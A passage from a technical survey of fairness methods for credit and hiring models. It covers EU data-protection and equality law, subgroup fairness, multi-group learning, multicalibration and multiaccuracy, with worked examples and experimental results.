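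- Its records explain why the processing was strictly necessary and why other data would not do.

Article 4a adds to the GDPR without replacing it. The amendment's preamble links the permission to the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest. As of July 1, 2026, a separate proposal to amend the GDPR was still before the EU's legislators (Addleshaw Goddard, 2026).

The permission came before the duty it supports, which is to examine data for bias. That duty will apply to providers of high-risk systems, including most credit scoring and recruitment tools, from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their developers substantially modify them. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duty starts on August 2, 2028.

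These conditions suit constrained training much better than separate thresholds. A lender can train a blind model, check it and delete the sensitive data. With separate thresholds, it has to process every new applicant's ethnicity for as long as it uses the rule, which is hard to reconcile with the condition on deletion. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions based on sensitive data. Estimating ethnicity may not avoid the problem, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2022 that data that indirectly reveal a sensitive characteristic can count as sensitive.

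### Positive action in Europe

A decision can be unlawful even if the law permits processing the data behind it. EU equality law prohibits direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment. It also prohibits indirect discrimination, where a neutral rule disadvantages a group and is not an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. An equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups is evidence that the original model was not necessary.

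The directives on race and on sex let member states adopt positive action, meaning measures that prevent or compensate for a group's disadvantages. Whether a private lender may take such measures on its own initiative therefore depends partly on national law. In employment, the Court of Justice has set narrow limits. In *Kalanke* (1995) it rejected a rule that automatically preferred women among equally qualified candidates, but in *Marschall* (1997) it accepted a similar preference that allowed for exceptions in individual cases. In *Abrahamsson* (2000) it ruled out preferring a woman over a better-qualified man merely because she was sufficiently qualified.

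A fixed lower threshold for one group looks like the automatic preferences that the Court rejected. A lender's best defence is that a lower score does not always mean a weaker applicant. In the earlier example of mislabelled repayers, the lower threshold for group 1 only made up for an error in the records. A lender with independent evidence of such an error has a much stronger case than one that only wants equal rates. The Court's judgments concerned competition for jobs, so it is uncertain how they apply to credit.

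The table shows the legal position on race and ethnicity in December 2026. "Allowed" in the last column means allowed if the organisation meets the conditions of Article 4a.

| Method | Uses of the group attribute | US hiring | US credit | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring the gap | Measuring | Allowed | Allowed for mortgages; contested with estimated groups | Allowed |
| Choosing among blind models | Measuring, choosing a model | Allowed | Contested | Allowed |
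| Constrained training of a blind model | Measuring, training | Contested | Contested | Data use allowed; decisions contested |
| Blind correction with estimated groups | Measuring, building the rule, deciding by estimate | Contested | Contested | Contested |
| Separate thresholds, corrected decisions or the two-step procedure | Measuring, building the rule, deciding | Barred | Barred | Contested |

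## Constraining many overlapping groups during training

A lender can close the gap between races and the gap between sexes and still treat some combinations of race and sex very differently. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give an example with two races and two sexes, in which all four combinations are equally common. With 100 applicants in each combination, the lender approves:

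| | Men | Women | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100 | 0 | 50% |
| White | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Approval rate | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Suppose equal numbers of Black men, Black women, White men and White women apply for loans, and a rule approves every Black man and every White woman and refuses everyone else. Audits by race and by sex find no gap in approval rates. If half of the people in each combination would repay, the rule also passes equalized odds, because the true and false positive rates are 50% for each race and each sex. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. It can happen without bad intent, because separate constraints for race and sex do not restrict the error rates within each combination.

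### Subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues propose applying the constraint to every group in a large collection of overlapping groups, such as all combinations of the protected attributes. For false positive rates (FPR), their definition of subgroup fairness requires, for every group g in the collection,

Pr(person is in g and Y = 0) · |FPR in g − overall FPR| ≤ γ

For demographic parity, the first factor is the group's share of the population and the second compares approval rates. In the example, Black men who would default are 12.5% of all applicants, and their false positive rate is 0.5 above the overall rate, so the weighted violation is 0.125 × 0.5 = 0.0625.

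The weighting by size leaves small groups with little protection. With γ = 0.005, the definition allows these differences from the overall false positive rate:

| Group's defaulters as a share of all applicants | Largest difference allowed |
|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 percentage points |
| 10% | 5 percentage points |
| 1% | 50 percentage points |
| 0.5% or less | Any |

Woodworth and colleagues rejected comparisons of population shares for this reason. Kearns and colleagues accept the weakness because nobody can measure the rates of very small groups reliably. A lender worried about a particular small group can add a separate constraint for it, but needs enough data on that group.

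The collection of groups cannot contain every possible group, since any imperfect rule is unfair to the group of people it gets wrong. Kearns and colleagues therefore require the collection to have a limited VC dimension. With m records, the weighted violation measured on the sample then differs from its true value by at most the order of √((d_H + d_G) · ln m / m), where d_H and d_G are the VC dimensions of the hypothesis class and the collection.

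### Why checking a rule is hard

With d yes-or-no attributes, a lender can define 2^d groups by requiring some subset of the attributes. Eighteen attributes give 262,144 groups, which a computer can still check one by one, but forty give more than a trillion. The obstacle is finding the worst group without checking them all, rather than getting enough data, because the number of records needed to estimate all these rates grows only in proportion to d.

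Kearns and colleagues prove that this search is equivalent to a standard learning problem, predicting the lender's decisions from the protected attributes alone. If the lender approves an unusually large share of some group, guessing "approved" for its members and "refused" for everyone else is right more often than chance. When the lender approves half of all applicants, the accuracy of this guess exceeds 50% by exactly twice the group's weighted violation of demographic parity. In the example, guessing that the lender approves only Black men is right for 75% of applicants, and the weighted violation is 0.25 · 0.5 = 0.125. The group with the largest weighted violation is therefore the one whose membership best predicts the decisions. For false positive rates, the same argument applies among people who would default.

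Weak agnostic learning means finding a better-than-chance rule when no rule in the class is perfect. Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fast algorithm always succeeds at it, even for simple classes such as combinations of attributes or linear rules. Auditing is hard for the same reason, so with many overlapping groups, even checking whether a finished rule is fair can be intractable. Woodworth and colleagues showed that finding a fair and accurate linear rule can also be intractable.

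The equivalence is also useful because it holds separately for each data set. If logistic regression or another common method predicts the decisions well on the lender's data, it also finds an unfair group there. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024), in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness*, note that nearly all work on the problem assumes a perfect auditing procedure, although no efficient one is known. Fast algorithms exist for learning linear rules when the data follow a normal or similar distribution, but attributes such as race and sex do not. A heuristic's failure to find a violation therefore proves little, although any violation it does find is real on the data at hand.

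### The learner and the auditor

The reductions approach, which handled a few groups by giving each constraint its own multiplier, becomes impractical with millions of groups. Kearns and colleagues turn training into a game between two procedures, a learner that trains classifiers and an auditor that looks for the group with the largest violation. In the version they implemented, each responds to the average of the other's past moves, which game theorists call fictitious play:

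1. Start with any classifier and no penalties.
2. The learner averages the auditor's penalties from all earlier rounds and converts them into costs. Refusing a repayer always costs 1. If a group has an average penalty of λ because its false positive rate is too high, approving a defaulter costs 1 + λ(1 − s) inside the group and 1 − λs outside it, where s is the group's share of all defaulters. A group whose rate is too low has the opposite effect. The learner then trains the classifier with the lowest total cost.
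3. The auditor calculates, for each defaulter, what share of the classifiers so far would approve that person. It trains a model on the protected attributes to find the group where this share differs most from the average, after weighting by size. If the violation exceeds γ, the auditor puts a penalty of fixed size C on that group alone. Otherwise it imposes no penalty.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3. The final rule draws one of the classifiers at random for each applicant.

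Suppose the game starts from the gerrymandered rule, the only features are race and sex, and each combination of the two has 50 repayers and 50 defaulters. The auditor picks Black men, and the average penalty is 2. Black men are a quarter of all defaulters, so approving a defaulter now adds 2.5 to the learner's loss among Black men and 0.5 among everyone else. Approving all Black men adds 125 to the loss, and refusing them adds 50. For each other combination, approval adds 25 and refusal adds 50. The learner therefore refuses all Black men and approves everyone else.

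This classifier is unfair in a different way, but the mixture of the two is fairer than the original. Using each on a random half of applicants gives a false positive rate of 100% for White women and 50% for the other three combinations. The largest weighted violation falls from 0.0625 to 0.047, and the auditor selects White women next.

Fictitious play is guaranteed to converge only in the limit. Kearns and colleagues prove that a polynomial number of rounds is enough for a slower version, in which the learner adds random noise to the costs. The final error is then within ν of that of the best mixture that satisfies the constraints, and no violation exceeds γ by more than a constant times ν. This guarantee requires both players to solve their learning problems perfectly, which is hard in the worst case. For 1,994 records, ν = 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, the proof also requires about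 6.6 million rounds, each with many training runs.

### Experiments with subgroup fairness

Kearns and colleagues tested fictitious play on records of 1,994 American communities. The model predicted whether a community was among the 30% with the most violent crime. The groups were all those that can be defined by a linear rule on 18 attributes, mostly about race. Both players used linear regression, and most runs had roughly settled after 6,000 to 8,000 rounds. The trade-off curve ran from an error of 12% with a weighted violation of 0.025 to an error of 21% with no violation that the auditor could find. Predicting low crime for every community has an error of 30%, so removing all the violation the auditor could find halved the model's advantage over that trivial rule.

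A smaller improvement in fairness raised the error much less. In *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning*, Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018) found a model for the same data that reduced the violation from 0.026 to less than 0.005 while raising the error from 12% to 16%. For a group whose low-crime communities make up 10% of the data, the difference in false positive rates would shrink from 26 percentage points to less than 5.

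The follow-up study also tested whether constraining single attributes would have been enough, by comparing the game with a version of the reductions approach that constrained each protected attribute separately.

| Data | Records | Protected attributes | Convergence of the game | Did single-attribute constraints do as well on subgroups? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities | 1,994 | 18 | Fairly quick | No |
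| Law students | 2,053 | 4 | Fairly quick | Nearly |
| Census income | 2,021 | 3 | None after about 180,000 rounds | No |
| School students | 396 | 5 | Less clear | No |

On the school data, the game removed the violation and raised the error by 2 percentage points. The single-attribute constraints raised the error by more than 3 points and still left a violation of 0.002. So gerrymandering does occur without anyone intending it, although the law-school data show that it is not inevitable. Even where the game did not converge, it produced many models with different combinations of error and violation, from which a lender could choose.

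The auditor is the weakest part of the method, since a poor one makes every model look fair. To test it, Kearns and colleagues ran the game on the communities data with only two protected attributes, the percentages of Black and White residents, and also checked 400 groups by brute force. At first the largest violation was 0.028, and 61% of the groups had one above 0.02. The false positive rate was initially higher in predominantly White communities, then after a few rounds in predominantly Black ones, then in predominantly White ones again. After 1,300 rounds, no group's violation exceeded 0.0028. This is good evidence that the heuristic works with two attributes, but it doesn't show how much the auditor misses with eighteen.

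Both studies measured everything on the training data, so they do not show how the models treat new cases. The theoretical guarantees are also weak in these experiments. With 122 features, 18 protected attributes and 1,994 records, the sampling-error formula gives about 0.74 before constants, far more than any violation in the experiments. With the penalty size the studies used, C = 10, the convergence theory allows violations to exceed γ by at least 0.1.

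### Matching the best model for each group

Equal rates become harder to justify as the number of groups grows. Rothblum and Yona (2021), in *Multi-group Agnostic PAC Learnability*, warn that with a rich collection of groups, a lender may be able to achieve parity only through trivial predictions or by deliberately deciding worse for some groups. They study a different goal, which they call multi-group agnostic learning. It requires a single rule f such that, for every group g,

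error of f in g ≤ error in g of the best model for g + ε

where the best model comes from a fixed hypothesis class. The best model may differ from group to group, so f itself may have to lie outside the class.

If the groups do not overlap, the lender can train a separate model for each one. When they do overlap, an applicant can belong to several groups. A Black woman, for example, belongs to the groups of Black applicants and of women, and the best models for those groups may disagree about her. A single rule, the Bayes-optimal one, still has the lowest possible error in every group.

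This argument works for any loss that averages over individuals, but not for error rates. Suppose 100 applicants have identical features, and half of them would repay. Group S consists of these people and 100 certain repayers, and group T consists of the same people and 100 certain defaulters. If the loss is the average of the false positive and false negative rates, refusing the 100 uncertain applicants gives a loss of 1/6 in S and approving them gives 1/2, because S has few defaulters and each one approved raises the false positive rate a lot. In T, refusing them gives 1/2 and approving them gives 1/6. No rule comes close to the best loss in both groups. If the loss counts errors instead, the groups no longer conflict, since either decision causes 50 errors in each.

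Tosh and Hsu (2021), in *Simple and near-optimal algorithms for hidden stratification and multi-group learning*, give a simple algorithm called Prepend. It builds a decision list, a series of instructions of the form "if the applicant is in group g, use model h":

1. Train the model with the lowest overall error. It decides for anyone the list does not cover.
2. Search all pairs of a group and a model for the one that most improves on the current rule within that group, after subtracting a margin for sampling error.
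3. If the improvement is at least as large as the margin, put the pair at the front of the list and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The first group on the list that contains an applicant determines which model decides. Suppose there are three models, which make these numbers of errors:

| Applicants | Number | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 20 | 120 | 100 |
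| White women | 400 | 80 | 40 | 100 |
| Black men | 100 | 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 160 | 200 | 230 |

The groups are all applicants, women and Black applicants, and the margin is 3 percentage points. Model 1 has the lowest overall error, 16%. Model 3 gives the largest improvement, reducing the error for Black applicants from 30% to 15%. In the next round, model 2 reduces the error for women from 20% to 10%. The finished list uses model 2 for women, model 3 for Black men and model 1 for White men. Its overall error is 8%. Its error among Black applicants is 10%, which is lower than any single model achieves for that group.

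The algorithm has to stop because every addition lowers the overall error by at least the margin times the group's share of the data. Here, the smallest group is Black applicants at 20%, so each addition lowers the error by at least 0.6 points and there can be at most 26 additions. The list is attribute-aware when its groups depend on race or sex, so a lender that uses it faces the same legal obstacles as one that uses separate thresholds.

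### Data and computation

The main drawback of Prepend is that its guarantee requires a lot of data. If every group makes up at least a share γ of the population (γ is not the limit on violations here), the number of records needed grows as 1/(ε³γ²). Tosh and Hsu also give an algorithm for which it grows as 1/(ε²γ). With ε = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, Prepend needs 200 times as many records, ignoring constants. The second algorithm treats each pair of a group and a model as an expert that is active only for members of its group. It processes the records one at a time and gives more weight to experts that do better than the combined prediction. But it has to track every pair, which is impossible when the classes are large or infinite, and the resulting rule is randomised.

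Two papers from 2026 address these limits. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) considers the case where, for every group, some model in the class makes no errors on that group. The number of records then needs to grow only as 1/ε, up to a logarithmic factor, and plain error minimisation achieves this. However, the lender has to minimise over a larger class, which contains every rule that agrees with some model from the original class within each group. This larger class can have an infinite VC dimension, but it does not overfit, because the goal only concerns errors within a group, where each rule behaves like one of the original models.

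Finding such a rule is NP-hard, even with few groups and a hypothesis class that is easy to train. Ardeshir and colleagues suggest training one model per group on half of the data and using the other half to learn how to combine them. This is fast if there are not too many groups. However, the approach can fail without the assumption of perfect models, which rarely makes sense for lending because applicants with the same features can have different outcomes. In one of their examples, the hypothesis class contains only "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone". Two overlapping groups have repayment rates of 58% and 33%, so the first group's best model approves and the second's refuses. Because the groups overlap, the larger class contains only the same two rules, and neither is best for both groups.

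*Sample-Optimal Multi-Group Learning with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) drops the assumption of perfect models. Its algorithm needs about (d_G + d_H)/ε² records, up to logarithmic factors, and the paper proves that under mild conditions no method can succeed with substantially fewer, regardless of computing power. Here ε limits a group's excess error multiplied by its share of the population, so an ε of 0.01 allows an excess of up to 10 percentage points in a group that makes up 10% of applicants.

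The algorithm repeatedly calls a learner that finds the best group-model pair for weighted data, so it does not have to list all pairs. Unless P = NP, separate learners for groups and models cannot always replace this joint learner efficiently. But an ordinary learner for the models is enough if each person belongs to at most k groups and the lender can list those groups. The algorithm then needs about (d_H + ln k)/ε² records and at most 2k/ε training runs. If the groups are combinations of five attributes, each person belongs to at most 32 of them, one for each subset of the attributes. With ε = 0.01, that means at most 6,400 training runs, which is feasible for a logistic regression but not for a large network.

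The lender may also not know in advance how costly a default will be. Balakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues (2025), in *Panprediction*, show how to learn one predicted probability from which the lender can derive nearly optimal decisions for every group under a wide range of losses. The number of records needed grows as 1/ε² for a randomised predictor and as 1/ε³ for a deterministic one.

### How this differs from equal error rates

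In the example with three models, the final error is 10% for women and 6% for men. The rule meets the multi-group goal because no model in the class does better for women. To equalise the two error rates with these models, the lender would have to make 20 more wrong decisions about men without helping any women. The multi-group goal never requires such levelling down.

However, it allows any disadvantage that the available models cannot remove. Unlike equalized odds, it gives the lender no incentive to collect better data on the group whose outcomes the lender predicts worst, because a group with uninformative features has a less demanding benchmark. It also does not distinguish between kinds of error. All 50 errors about women could be refusals of creditworthy applicants, while all 30 errors about men could be loans to people who default. The lender can weight wrongful refusals more heavily,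 but the weighted loss is still an average over individuals, and the groups' rates of wrongful refusal may remain far apart.

How much the guarantee protects a group also depends on the lender's choices. Rothblum and Yona point out that a lender who wants to discriminate could remove the features that identify a group, or choose a hypothesis class in which every model is bad for that group. The rule would then meet the goal and still treat the group badly. Anyone judging such a rule should therefore check which groups the lender included and whether a richer class contains a better model for any of them.

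## Correcting a score for many overlapping groups after training

Subgroup constraints and multi-group learning both involve training new models. A lender that already has a score can instead use held-out data to correct it for many overlapping groups. The usual aim is to make the score accurate in every group, not to equalize error rates.

### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, define two conditions for a collection of groups that may overlap. A score is multiaccurate if, for every group S in the collection,

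|average score in S − share of S with a positive outcome| ≤ α

It is multicalibrated if, for every group S and every score v,

|v − share with a positive outcome among people in S with score v| ≤ α

where the second condition may fail for up to a share α of each group, because some scores are too rare to check. (The original definitions use people's true probabilities instead of their outcomes, which makes little difference in large groups.)

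The score in this invented population of 200 applicants meets the first condition but not the second.

| Group | Score | Applicants | Would repay | Repayment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| 0 | 0.4 | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 1 | 0.8 | 50 | 30 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 50 | 30 | 60% |

The average score is 0.6 in both groups, and 60% of each group would repay, so the score is multiaccurate with α = 0. It is also calibrated over the whole population, since 80 of the 100 people with a score of 0.8 would repay, and 40 of the 100 with a score of 0.4. But within each group, every score is off by 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender refuses half of group 1, even though they are as likely to repay as the half it approves.

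The strength of multicalibration's guarantee depends on the collection of groups. If the collection contains only groups 0 and 1, the lender can meet the condition by giving everyone their group's average. The sparse score in the earlier example from Woodworth and colleagues did this, ignoring the useful feature X. If the collection also includes the people with X = 1 and those with X = 0, the sparse score fails, because people with the same score repay at different rates depending on X. Correcting these errors gives the Bayes-optimal score. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend a rich collection, such as every group defined by a combination of four attributes.

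### The correction algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues correct a score as follows:

1. Start from the existing score and divide the range from 0 to 1 into narrow bands.
2. For each group and band, find the held-out people who belong to the group and have a current score in the band. Skip combinations that contain too small a share of the group.
3. Compare these people's average score with the share of them who had a positive outcome.
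4. If the two differ by more than α, add the difference to the score of everyone in the combination, keeping scores between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the new scores until no combination needs a shift.
6. Give everyone in a band the band's average score.

Suppose that women under 30 with a score of 0.30 make up 4% of applicants, and that 45% of them repay. The algorithm raises their score to 0.45. Their average squared error was 0.45 · 0.7² + 0.55 · 0.3² = 0.27, and it is now 0.45 · 0.55² + 0.55 · 0.45² = 0.2475. For the whole population, squared error falls by

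share · difference² = 0.04 · 0.15² = 0.0009

A shift for women under 30 can spoil the calibration of an overlapping group, so the algorithm may have to correct that group again. It still stops eventually, because every shift lowers the squared error, which cannot fall below zero. A score with a squared error of 0.25 allows at most 277 shifts of this size.

It is also why accuracy does not fall, at least when accuracy means squared error and the measured rates are correct. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (2023) notes that the same holds for any proper loss, though the corrected model is more complex than the original. The formal guarantee is weaker than this argument suggests, because it allows the squared distance from the true probabilities to rise by up to 6α.

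With real data, a shift can make the score less accurate. The shift of 0.15 lowers the squared error for new applicants only if the true difference is more than 0.075, half the measured one. If the lender's held-out data contain 100 of these women, the margin of error for their repayment rate is almost 0.10, so the true difference could well be below 0.075. The risk grows when the lender reuses the same records in every round, because earlier results determine which people it examines next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore add random noise to the measured rates and reveal a rate only when it clearly differs from the current score.

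Step 2 takes time proportional to the number of groups. A learner that predicts the score's errors can replace the full search, but in the worst case this is as hard as the search for unfair subgroups in the previous section.

### Correcting a model without seeing inside it

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, apply the weaker condition to classifiers that a customer can use but not inspect. In their algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, a simple model called the auditor learns to predict the classifier's errors from people's features, which need not include race or sex. If its predictions correlate with the real errors by more than α, the algorithm lowers the scores that the auditor predicts are too high, raises those it predicts are too low, and audits again. It also audits people with scores above one half separately from those below, because wrong acceptances and wrong refusals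 may have different causes.

Kim and colleagues tested the algorithm on a neural network that classified faces as male or female. The network had been trained on more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities and was 98.4% accurate on similar ones. One test used LFW+a, a set of photographs in which 79% of people are men. The other used PPB, which is more balanced by sex and skin colour but provided only 855 photographs for the correction and 415 for the test. For comparison, they also retrained the network's last two layers on the photographs used for the correction. The table shows the error rates.

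| Photographs | People | Original | Corrected | Partly retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW+a | Women | 23.1% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| LFW+a | Black women | 20.4% | 8.2% | 11.6% |
| LFW+a | Men | 0.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| LFW+a | All | 5.4% | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| PPB | Women | 21.6% | 6.5% | 3.8% |
| PPB | Dark-skinned women | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| PPB | Men | 0.4% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| PPB | All | 9.9% | 3.9% | 2.2% |

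(For the corrected network on LFW+a, the paper gives an overall error of 4.1%, but its figures for women and men imply 4.9%.)

The correction greatly reduced the errors for women, especially dark-skinned women, but more than quadrupled the error for men on both sets. Kim and colleagues prove a "do-no-harm" guarantee, but it only limits a group's new error to three times the old one plus 4β, where β depends on α and the size of the group. With β = 1%, men's error on LFW+a could have risen to 6.1% without violating the guarantee. Partial retraining had a lower overall error on both sets, though the correction did better when very few photographs were available.

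In another experiment, they corrected an income classifier with 3,017 census records, after removing race and sex from the data. The corrected classifier was more accurate overall than four separate networks trained on the same records, one for each combination of race and sex. The comparison favored the corrected classifier, because each network was trained on only part of a small sample.

These results may not carry over to lending. Kim and colleagues assume that the features determine the correct label, which is roughly true of faces but not of loan applicants. They can bound a group's classification error only if a simple function of the features predicts the labels in that group well. For loans, a multiaccurate score can have the right average in every group and still rank people badly within those groups.

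### Why error rates stay unequal

A multicalibrated score can have very different error rates in different groups. The score in the introduction, which gave true positive rates of 0.9 and 0.7, was already multicalibrated for both groups, so the algorithm would leave it unchanged.

Correction can even widen the equalized-odds gap. In the table of 200 applicants, the original score with a threshold of 0.5 gives false positive rates of 0 in group 0 and 0.5 in group 1. The corrected scores are 1.0 and 0.2 in group 0 and 0.6 for everyone in group 1. With the same threshold, the lender approves all of group 1, including every defaulter, so the false positive rate there is 1. Wrong decisions fall from 60 to 50, but the equalized-odds gap rises from 0.5 to 1.

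Hébert-Johnson and colleagues defend this with a weather example. A forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts match how often it rained, but the dry days in the first city had an 80% forecast of rain and those in the second had 20%. They see no discrimination in this difference, because nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry. They make the same argument about Tay-Sachs disease, which is more common among Ashkenazi Jews. An accurate test may produce more false positives in that group, but lowering its members' predicted risk to equalise the rates would not help them.

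They do not claim that this solves the whole problem. Multicalibration takes the recorded outcomes as given, so it does not correct for biased records or for past discrimination that made people less able to repay. It also offers little protection if the features cannot distinguish good risks from bad ones within a group. They suggest that a lender could apply an equalized-odds correction to a multicalibrated score.

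### One score for many fairness constraints

Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness*, work out when this two-stage approach gives the best result. Their main case requires similar false positive rates in many overlapping groups. As in subgroup fairness, the constraint weights each group's difference from the overall rate by the share of the population that is in the group and would default.

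With k overlapping groups, there can be 2^k combinations of memberships, and ordinary post-processing would need a threshold for each. Globus-Harris and colleagues show that k numbers are enough. Each group g has a price λ, which is positive if its false positive rate would otherwise be too high. Let β be the share of all defaulters who belong to g. Adding the prices to the cost of errors gives the rule

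approve if score > c / (1 + c), where c = 1 + Σ λ · (1 − β if the person is in g, or −β if not)

Suppose the multiplier is 0.4 for women and 0.5 for Black applicants, and that women make up half of all defaulters and Black applicants a fifth. A Black woman has c = 1 + 0.4 · 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.8 = 1.6, so her threshold is 0.62. The threshold is 0.55 for Black men, 0.52 for White women and 0.41 for White men. With ten overlapping groups, ten multipliers would determine up to 1,024 thresholds.

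The lender can find the prices without any new outcomes, because it can calculate error rates from the scores. If it approves 100 people in a group with a score of 0.7, it expects 30 of them to default. This works only if the score is right on average for the people concerned, so the score must be multicalibrated with respect to:

- the groups in the fairness constraint,
- the people whom each model h in a chosen hypothesis class approves,
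- the members of each group whom h approves,
- the people whom the final threshold rule approves at each score.

The last condition is necessary because those people might not form one of the original groups. In the example, the lender approves everyone with a score of 0.58 except Black women.

If the score meets these conditions, the final rule satisfies the constraints and is about as accurate as the best fair model in the class, including random mixtures of models. It may be less accurate than the best fair rule overall, so the guarantee is weak if the class contains only poor models. But the result addresses the main weakness of post-processing. In the example where the sparse score left out X, the class included a rule that copied X, so the conditions rule out the sparse score and require a correction that restores the information in X.

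The lender can later change the tolerance, drop a constraint or switch to another criterion, such as equal approval rates, and reuse the same score. The reductions approach has to start again after each change, and it needs roughly log(number of groups)/ε² training runs to come within ε of the best solution. Most of the work in post-processing is in the multicalibration step, which Globus-Harris and colleagues estimate takes about as much data and computation as solving one constrained training problem.

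Unlike LinearPost, the final rule needs each applicant's group memberships as input, so it faces the same legal obstacles as other group-specific thresholds. Experiments by Globus-Harris and colleagues on Pennsylvania census data support the theory but are only preliminary.

### How much data multicalibration needs

If every group makes up at least a share γ of the population, the multicalibration algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues needs on the order of log(number of groups)/(α^5.5 · γ^1.5) labelled records. Multiaccuracy needs on the order of log(number of groups)/(α² · γ). With α and γ both 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, these bounds come to 10 million records for multicalibration and 1,000 for multiaccuracy.

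Newer results come much closer to the minimum. They use a different measure of error, which adds up a group's miscalibration over all scores, weighting each score by its share of the population. According to Okoroafor (2026), in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*, Collina and colleagues proved in 2026 that about 1/ε³ records, up to logarithmic factors, are necessary and sufficient to bring this error below ε for a finite collection of groups. Their method produces a random score. Noarov and Roth then achieved the same rate with a fixed score, which always gives the same applicant the same number. Both methods must go through the groups one by one.

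Okoroafor's algorithm uses an ordinary learner to find the relevant groups. Earlier methods of this kind needed about 1/ε⁷ records or more, while this one needs about d/ε³, where d is the VC dimension of the collection of groups. Once d exceeds about 1/ε, no method that makes a reasonable number of calls to such a learner can do substantially better. With d = 20 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives 20,000 records, compared with about 3,000 for a method that can list all the groups. But the algorithm may call the learner about d/ε⁶ times, or 20 million times here, so for now the result is mainly of theoretical interest.

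An ε of 0.1 is also very lenient. The women under 30 in the worked example, whose score was wrong by 15 percentage points, add only 0.04 · 0.15 = 0.006 to the error. A limit strict enough to rule out such a mistake in every group would require several million records. A lender that already suspects a problem in this one group could measure the group's repayment rate to within five percentage points with about 9,500 records.

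Okoroafor proves that even approximating the multicalibration error of a given score is intractable in general, including for some collections of groups where learning a good score is easy. A regulator could still get a rough estimate. For a score with ten possible values, for example, fewer than 40 training runs give an estimate within a factor of about three, plus a small sampling error.

### When the correction is unnecessary

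The lender cannot train the model on records it keeps for the correction. Hansen, Devic and colleagues (2024), in *When is Multicalibration Post-Processing Necessary?*, tested whether the correction is worth the lost training data. They ran about 40,000 experiments on eight data sets, which included tables, images and text. The ten kinds of model they used ranged from simple decision trees to language models with 90 million parameters. They split the data between training and correction for the corrected models, and let the uncorrected models train on all of it except the validation data.

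*Who's the (Multi-)Fairest of Them ALL* (Halevy, Hou and Badrinath, 2025) summarises results on tabular data, where models that were already well calibrated overall tended to be fairly well calibrated in each group too. The correction did not reduce the calibration error of the worst-off group for logistic regression, random forests or simple neural networks. It helped with support vector machines, decision trees and naive Bayes models, but overall accuracy tended to fall where it did. The outcome also depended heavily on the algorithm's settings.

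The result for support vector machines is unsurprising because hinge loss does not lead to probabilities. The results for the other models fit the argument about squared error. If a shift would reduce the error, a good learner should already have made an equivalent change, provided its model class can represent it. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* develops this idea for neural networks. But Globus-Harris and Livni Navon (2026) point out in *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* that a developer cannot use the theory to determine which groups a particular network covers.

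Hansen and colleagues also tried two standard methods that ignore groups. Platt scaling fits a smooth curve from the score to the outcome, and isotonic regression fits a rising step function. Both sometimes did nearly as well as the multicalibration algorithms, with much less computation. The multicalibration algorithms worked best on the large image and text data sets.

These experiments used at most 15 groups at a time, each with at least 0.5% of the population, so they provide little evidence about very small groups. Halevy and colleagues used up to 81 groups, as many as 55 of which had less than 0.25% of the population. They trained neural networks to predict income or employment in ten American states over four years, and set aside 25% of the training data for the correction. To compensate for having fewer training records, they trained on artificial records that each blended the features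 and outcomes of two real people. Blending and correction together improved their combined measure of accuracy and multicalibration by up to 14.2% on average.

### Correction at Meta

Meta's experience with the correction has been more positive. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGRAD*, describe a method that the company uses on hundreds of models, which together produce over a million predictions per second. They found that engineers struggled to define groups in advance, so MCGrad asks only for a list of features:

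1. Train a set of small decision trees to correct the current score, using the features and the score itself as inputs. The trees can then find groups and score ranges where the score is wrong.
2. Multiply the result by a constant chosen to reduce the loss.
3. Repeat with the new score, and stop when the loss on validation data no longer falls. If the first round does not help, keep the original score.

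Tax and colleagues started from a logistic regression on each of eleven public data sets, which had between 11,000 and 3.2 million records. They measured the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any group, first across a large number of groups and then across the small sets of groups that Hansen and colleagues had used. The table gives the average reduction in this measure.

| Method | Many groups | Groups from Hansen and colleagues |
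|---|---|---|
| MCGrad | 56.1% | 54% |
| A single round of boosting with specified groups | 11.9% | 51% |
| Isotonic regression | 9.6% | 16% |
| Algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues | 1.4% | 36% |

MCGrad also improved the average log loss by 10.4%. Tax and colleagues conclude that isotonic regression is not a good substitute and that multicalibration need not reduce accuracy, contrary to Hansen and colleagues. The benchmark is weak evidence for this because MCGrad adds many trees to a simple linear model, and trees trained on the same data from the start might have done as well.

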